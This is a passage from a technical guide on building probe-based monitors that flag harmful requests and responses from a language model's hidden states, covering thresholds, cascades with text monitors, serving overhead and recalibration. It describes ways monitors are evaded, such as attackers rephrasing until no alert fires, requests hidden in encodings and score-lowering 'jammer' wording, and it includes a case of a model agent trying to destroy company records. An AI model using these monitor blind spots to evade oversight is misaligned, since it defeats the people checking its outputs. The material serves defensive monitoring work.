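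Further training of the language model can also move the direction. In Gemma 3, instruction tuning rotated it by about 73 degrees. When applied to the tuned model, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, while a newly fitted direction caught 75.1%. In the other three model families, the direction moved less and AUROC fell by at most 0.01. A developer who updates the model should retest the probe even if the architecture hasn't changed.

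### A harmful request doesn't mean a harmful response

Even a probe that detects harmful requests perfectly doesn't show how the model will behave. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. A probe trained to detect harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a high score, 0.998, and a second probe, trained to predict harmful responses, correctly gave it a low one, 0.069.

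The distinction between harm and topic matters when someone uses a probe to evaluate a model. If a newly trained model has lower probe scores on a set of harmful prompts, it may have become safer, or the probe may recognise the requests less well. High scores don't show that the model is dangerous, since it may refuse every request.

In an earlier part of the study, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.98 for harmful requests but only 0.83 for harmful behaviour. A pool of text monitors had 0.90 and 0.84, so the probes' advantage disappeared when the task changed from classifying requests to classifying responses. The size of the advantage also depended on the baseline, as the probes appeared to be ahead by 0.40 when compared with a simple detector that searched responses for refusal phrases.

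That experiment also had a shortcut, because some prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both the training and test data. In a different scenario, response length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama. Li and colleagues fixed the numbering, kept repeated requests in the same split, and trained new probes on the last token of the prompt.

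The new probes predicted each model's behaviour before it had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 on the other three models. On Llama, the AUROC was still 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so the probe wasn't just separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

The probe might still have been detecting the topic. If a model always refuses to describe violence but often writes misleading articles, a probe can predict its behaviour from the subject of the request. Matched pairs would help with this too, if each pair contained two requests on the same subject, one that the model answers and one that it refuses. The labels also came from language models, and a probe can learn to copy those models' errors.

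A developer who wants to detect harmful responses should therefore train and test the probe on responses. Alfano and colleagues did so using their chunk labels, and the probe learned to stop flagging once the model had safely refused.

### Reading the attention weights

When a probe flags a text, it is natural to look at which tokens got the most weight. But a token's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its value:

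contribution of token t = a_t × (v·h_t)

In the five-token example, token 4 has a weight of 0.207 and a value of 1, so it contributes 0.207 to the score of 1.67. Token 3 contributes 1.691. Token 4 has more than a third of token 3's weight but contributes only about an eighth as much. If its value were 0, it would contribute nothing but still have 21% of the weight.

A heavily weighted token can lower the probe's score and so be a reason the probe did not flag a text. In McKenzie and colleagues' "jammer" prompt, the words "research" and "purposes" lowered the score, but a display that highlighted tokens by weight alone would suggest that they raised it.

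Contributions can mislead as well, because tokens compete for weight. If the probe leaves out token t and shares its weight among the others in proportion, the score without the offset becomes

score without token t = (s − a_t × (v·h_t)) / (1 − a_t)

Leaving out token 4 gives a score of (1.67 − 0.207)/0.793, or about 1.84. The score rises even though token 4's contribution was positive, because its value of 1 is below the weighted average of the other tokens. Leaving out token 3 lowers the score to −0.05. A useful display would show each token's weight, its value and the score without it.

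### Removing and replacing tokens

Leaving a token out of the average tests only the probe's final calculation. The other tokens' hidden states stay the same, including whatever the language model copied into them from the omitted token. To find out whether a word affects the probe's score, the developer has to change the text and run the language model again.

When the question "how do I set it off?" follows a sentence about a pipe bomb, the probe may give most of its weight to "it", which is harmless by itself. If the developer changes "pipe bomb" to "firework" and the score at "it" drops, the evidence came from the earlier sentence. If the score stays high, the probe is probably reacting to the phrase "set it off", and it will raise false alarms about fireworks. Masking the words "pipe bomb" inside the probe couldn't distinguish these two cases.

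Replacing a word is usually better than deleting it, because deletion can leave an ungrammatical sentence unlike anything in the training data. A replacement can also read oddly, as in "make a bread", so it's best to try several. Changing the harmful detail but keeping the phrasing tests whether the probe relies on style. Rewording the text without removing the harm shows whether the probe still detects it.

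These checks explain the probe's score but not how the language model decides what to write. The developer trained q and v after the model was finished, and the model never uses them. A probe can extract information from a hidden state even if that information has no effect on the answer. Replacing a word changes everything the model computes from it, so the score and the answer can both change without the direction v having caused the change in the answer.

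Testing whether the direction v affects the model's output requires changing the hidden states along v and observing what the model does. The results can still be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used three methods to estimate how strongly such directions affect a model's output, and in all four model families, the methods gave different results for which effects were largest.

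## Setting thresholds and running the probe beside a model

A probe that detects harm rather than just the topic can still be nearly useless if its threshold is wrong. Harmful conversations are rare, so even a probe that makes few mistakes can produce mostly false alerts.

### Starting from the false-alarm budget

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A probe with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its 10,089 alerts are correct. The share of alerts that are correct is called precision:

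precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of conversations that are harmful.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

The table is optimistic because a probe with a higher threshold also misses more harm. When Alfano and colleagues raised their thresholds to lower the target false-positive rate on harmless sessions from 5% to 1%, recall on harmful sessions fell from 93.0% to 71.0% for the fixed-query probe and from 94.1% to 80.2% for the recurrent probe. The gap between the two probes grew from 1.1 to 9.2 percentage points.

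The developer should therefore first decide how many false alarms to tolerate, then choose the threshold that produces that number and accept the resulting recall. If reviewers can read 500 alerts a day and 90 of those are correct, up to 410 can be false alarms, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. If an alert interrupts the user, the limit is the number of innocent users the company is willing to interrupt.

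Measuring such low false-alarm rates takes a lot of harmless text. Alfano and colleagues had 3,846 harmless validation sessions, so the recurrent probe's 1% threshold depended on 38 false alarms. At a 0.01% threshold, the same sessions would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. One of the study's text monitors flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.12%, or 1,200 per million sessions. A developer needs about 100,000 harmless conversations to base a 0.01% threshold on ten false alarms.

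Ordinary traffic is convenient for setting the threshold because nearly all of it is harmless. At a 1% false-positive rate, the few harmful conversations in it make almost no difference. But at 0.01%, nearly half the flagged conversations in the example are harmful, and a developer who counts them as false alarms will set the threshold too high. Someone has to read the highest-scoring conversations and remove the harmful ones before the developer sets the threshold.

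### Calibrating on whole conversations

The false-positive rate that matters is usually the share of harmless conversations with at least one alert, not the rate per token or chunk, because a single alert can interrupt a conversation.

Alfano and colleagues also use separate thresholds for requests and responses, because harmless requests and harmless responses have different distributions of scores. They first choose a reference threshold for each, so that the same share of harmless requests and harmless responses crosses it. Each conversation then gets a margin:

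margin = the highest value, over all chunks, of (chunk's highest score − reference threshold for its type)

Finally, they move both thresholds by the same amount, δ, until at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation conversations have a margin of δ or more.

Suppose the reference thresholds are 1 for requests and 2 for responses, and the developer can accept one false alarm in these five harmless conversations.

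| Conversation | Highest request score | Highest response score | Request margin | Response margin | Conversation margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.2 | 2.3 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.9 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| E | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With δ = 0.7, only conversation D raises an alarm, and the final thresholds are 1.7 for requests and 2.7 for responses. A single threshold for both would have to be above 2.3 to avoid flagging conversation C. At 2.4, it would miss a harmful request scoring 2.0, which the separate thresholds catch, but it would catch a harmful response scoring 2.5, which they miss. Separate thresholds are therefore not always better, and Alfano and colleagues did not compare their method with other ways of setting the two thresholds.

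The method kept false positive rates similar for requests and responses on the test data. At the 5% setting, the recurrent probe flagged 10.5% of harmless requests and 10.9% of harmless responses, counting those in harmful sessions. But harmful responses were harder to catch. At the 1% setting, the recurrent probe caught 71.4% of harmful requests and 62.3% of harmful responses, while the fixed-query probe caught 46.5% and 42.0%. A company that cares most about what its model writes could lower the response threshold and raise the request threshold to offset the extra flags.

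A threshold also depends on the traffic used to set it. These are the recurrent probe's false alarms on harmless sessions from five sources, all with the same thresholds:

| Source | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attack campaign | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Real deployment data | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 1.75% | 19.30% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 3.61% | 9.64% |
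| SWE-chat coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |

The Gray Swan percentages are consistent with one and 11 false alarms in 57 sessions, so they are very uncertain. Even without them, false alarm rates at the 5% setting ranged from 0.56% to 9.64%. The average over the main test set was 5.44%, close to the target, but it would be a poor forecast for a service whose users are mostly programmers or mostly security researchers, so the developer should calibrate the threshold on the service's own traffic.

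### What to do at an alert

The least intrusive response is to log the conversation for later review. The user notices nothing, so a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time, but the harm may be done before anyone reads the log. The system can also send the conversation to a text monitor. This takes extra computation, and it delays the answer if the system holds the answer back while the monitor runs.

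The system can also steer the model towards a safe response, for example by adding a message to the conversation. After a false alarm, the user may get an overly cautious answer but can usually carry on. Stopping the response is more disruptive, but it may be necessary when the model is an agent about to run a harmful command, such as deleting a database, because a later review can't undo the damage.

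These actions can have different thresholds on the same probe score. A developer might choose thresholds that log 1% of harmless conversations, send 0.1% to a text monitor and stop 0.01%. Steering and stopping need the latest score, not the rolling maximum.

Alfano and colleagues tested how early their probes raise alerts by replaying attacks on Beam, the Reflection AI model that the probes monitor. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had made 15,507 attempts to get harmful help with 88 tasks, and 1,282 of those attempts had succeeded. At the 5% setting, the recurrent probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attempts before the answer began and 24 more during it. If every flagged attack counts as blocked, the success rate falls from 8.27% to 0.56%. If only alerts before the answer count, it falls to 0.72%, so steering the model at the request stage could provide most of the benefit.

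For an attacker who can keep trying, the success rate per task matters more than the rate per attempt. Shade averaged about 176 attempts per task. Before monitoring, at least one attempt succeeded on 77 of the 88 tasks. With the probe, 16 tasks (18%) still had at least one unflagged success, which is far fewer than before but a much higher rate than the 0.56% per attempt.

The attacks were also recorded against Beam without the probe, so Shade could not adapt its attacks to the probe. An attacker who can tell when an attempt triggers an alert could rephrase it until it doesn't. The replay shows that the probe recognises attacks that get past the model's own safety training, but the 0.56% figure is probably too low for attackers who adapt.

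### Passing uncertain cases to a text monitor

A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and a text monitor for the rest. Kramár and colleagues define it with two thresholds, τ_1 and τ_2:

- If the probe's score is τ_1 or lower, the cascade classifies the text as harmless.
- If the score is between τ_1 and τ_2, the text monitor decides.
- If the score is τ_2 or higher, the cascade classifies the text as harmful.

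For the service with a million conversations a day, we assume the text monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Probe score | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_2 or higher | 65 | 10 | 65 | 10 |
| Between the thresholds | 30 | 20,000 | 27 | 20 |
| τ_1 or lower | 5 | 979,890 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 92 | 30 |

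The cascade catches 92 harmful conversations with 30 false alarms, so 75% of its alerts are correct. The text monitor alone would catch 90 with about 1,000 false alarms, and it would have to read every conversation instead of 2% of them.

This depends on the text monitor being as accurate on the uncertain cases as on other conversations. It may well be less accurate on them, because conversations that confuse the probe are often hard to judge. If the monitor flagged 1% of the harmless conversations between the thresholds, there would be 210 false alarms and precision would fall to 30%.

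The lower threshold also limits recall. The text monitor never gets the five harmful conversations below τ_1, so even a perfect monitor couldn't raise recall above 95%. To keep the probe from stopping anyone on its own, a developer can remove τ_2 and send every conversation above τ_1 to the monitor. In this example, the cascade would then catch about 86 harmful conversations and raise about 20 false alarms.

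Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as Flash, so nearly all of the pair's cost comes from the texts the probe passes on to Flash. A cost of one-fiftieth therefore implies passing on about 2% of texts. The study also reports that passing on 8% gives a lower error than either detector alone. That would cost about one-twelfth as much as using Flash on everything, unless the texts passed on were much shorter than average. The two results probably come from different threshold settings.

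The error bars are wide, as the study warns, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy improvement. The weighted error also counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can miss fewer attacks than the text monitor alone while using the monitor less than 10% of the time, so the gain doesn't come only from fewer false alarms. But their test data contain far more attacks and hard negatives than real traffic. In deployment, the share of texts passed on to the monitor could be lower for a general chatbot and higher for a tool that security researchers use all day.

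### Combining the two scores

Anthropic's researchers had already found probes useful as a first stage. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. A detector made by fine-tuning the model's final layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. A probe alone therefore performs well for the little computation it needs, but it doesn't replace a large text monitor.

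*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's 2026 study, uses a cascade and combines the linear probe's score with that of a separate text classifier. The resulting system needed one-fortieth of the computation of the study's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 500 refusals a day for a service with a million daily conversations.

Combining scores differs from a cascade because both detectors contribute to the same decision. Suppose a developer averages the two scores and uses a threshold of 0.6. A harmful text with a probe score of 0.9 and a text-monitor score of 0.4 averages 0.65, so the system catches it although the text monitor alone would miss it. A harmless text with scores of 0.7 and 0.2 averages 0.45, so the system doesn't flag it as the probe alone would. Averaging scores for every text requires running the monitor on all traffic, but a developer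 can average only for the texts that a cascade passes to the monitor.

Averaging helps only if the detectors make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful texts and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful texts get past both. That figure rises to 10% if they miss the same texts, because the second detector catches nothing the first missed.

The probe and a text monitor will probably make somewhat different errors, because a text monitor reads the words and applies a written policy, while the probe uses what the monitored model has computed about them. If a user hides a request in a code that the monitored model can read but a smaller text monitor can't, the monitored model's hidden states may still contain evidence of harm. A text monitor can follow a rule that a legitimate penetration test needs the owner's permission, while a probe may have learned only that penetration tests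 are suspicious. However, the two will share some errors if a developer trains both on the same mistaken labels.

In Alfano and colleagues' tests on long sessions, their recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at the 5% setting, and the text monitor Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. On isolated requests at the 1% setting, the fixed-query probe caught 71.2% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 57.6%. However, the probe also flagged 2.40% of the harmless security questions, compared with 0.13% for Kimi K3.

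In one session, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as routine offboarding. The probe flagged both the request and the model's attempt to carry it out. Kimi K3 flagged neither, scoring them 55 and 50 out of 100 against thresholds of 63 and 73. The researchers chose this example to illustrate how the two detectors can differ, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. A developer deciding whether to pay for both detectors can run them on the same harmful texts and count how many they both miss.

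### Arithmetic cost and serving cost

A probe adds almost no arithmetic to running the model. Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe needs about 688,000 operations per token. Beam uses 23 billion parameters per token, which takes roughly 46 billion operations, so the probe adds about 0.0015%. A text monitor the size of Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, needs about 300,000 times as many operations as the probe for each token it processes from scratch.

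But running a probe on a live service also means moving hidden states to it, scheduling its work and waiting for its scores. Alfano and colleagues built theirs into SGLang, a program for serving language models, and ran Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs. They put the probe either on one of those four or on a fifth GPU of its own. In both cases, users received each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, the results were:

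| | Without the probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output per second | – | −4.8% | −0.6% |
| Change in output per second for each GPU | – | −4.8% | About −20% |
| Median time to finish a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

On the shared GPU, the percentage loss of output was about 3,000 times the probe's share of the arithmetic. Roughly 0.8 percentage points of that loss came from a slightly longer measurement period, but the rest is far more than you would expect from the extra operations. The median wait for the first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

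The fifth GPU nearly eliminates the loss of output, but it means paying for 25% more hardware. A probe this small probably leaves most of that GPU idle, so sharing it among several copies of the model might be much cheaper. The benchmark didn't test sharing. It also used only two 20-minute runs per setting, so small differences between the arrangements may not be reliable.

A single-head attention probe would probably take similar resources to serve as the recurrent probe, since Alfano and colleagues' fixed-query version needs only 5% fewer operations and has to receive the same hidden states. The mask makes little difference to the number of operations, but it affects how much the system must store between turns. Serving programs often keep part of the computation from earlier turns to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation. The hidden states of the old tokens are then no longer available,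 so the system must also save the probe's state. That state is very small for a single-head probe with a causal mask or a short sliding window.

A service that only logs alerts can send tokens to users without waiting for the probe's scores. This should remove most of the delay, but it means the service can't stop a harmful response before any of it reaches the user.

### Probes in production

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

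Companies that don't develop a model can also build such monitors if they have its weights. *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3* (Lubana, Watts and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Alfano and colleagues note that Goodfire also built its probes into the program that serves the model but didn't release that integration openly. Alfano and colleagues published instructions for SGLang and for vLLM, another widely used serving program, so other teams can more easily measure the overhead on their own hardware.

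A developer should check that the live probe makes the same decisions as the one tested offline, because a mistake in the chat format or the saved state could change the scores without a visible error. Alfano and colleagues replayed one session through SGLang, feeding the text in blocks of 8,192 tokens and carrying the probe's state from block to block. The decisions on all 16 chunks matched the offline ones. One session is a very small test, so a developer should replay many more, including some that reuse stored computation from earlier turns.

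### When to recalibrate or retrain

A probe works with one model and one policy, so a change to either can make it unreliable. The work needed to make it reliable again depends on what changed.

| Change | What the developer can keep | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Texts and labels | Hidden states, probe, thresholds |
| New policy on what counts as harmful | Texts and hidden states | Labels, probe, thresholds |
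| New kinds of users or tasks | Existing training data | Thresholds, and the probe if it ranks the new texts badly |

A developer can reduce the labelling needed for a new model version by reusing an old training set and running its text through the new model to get the hidden states. Alfano and colleagues used this method with Beam, training on many conversations that other models had written. However, a probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1's conversations had a partial AUROC of 0.897 on Beam's, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's own, so it is worth adding conversations from the new model as they become available.

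A new policy takes more work to adopt because it can change the labels. The text monitors in the study received their policy as a prompt with 42 detailed rules, so a developer can change a rule by editing a paragraph. To update the probe, the developer has to relabel the affected chunks and train again. A text monitor can therefore apply the new policy while the developer prepares a new probe.

Changes in traffic are harder to notice because nobody announces them, but the alert rate can give a useful warning. When harm is rare, the alert rate is close to the false-positive rate, so a rise from 1% to 3% almost certainly means the probe is raising more false alarms. A higher threshold will bring the alert rate back down, but the developer should check recall before assuming the problem is fixed.

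The alert rate doesn't show how much harm the probe misses. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the probe misses a tenth of those, only about one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations will probably contain none. Reviewing conversations just below the threshold should find more misses for the same effort. It won't find attacks that get very low scores, so the developer also needs to keep testing the probe on new labeled attacks.
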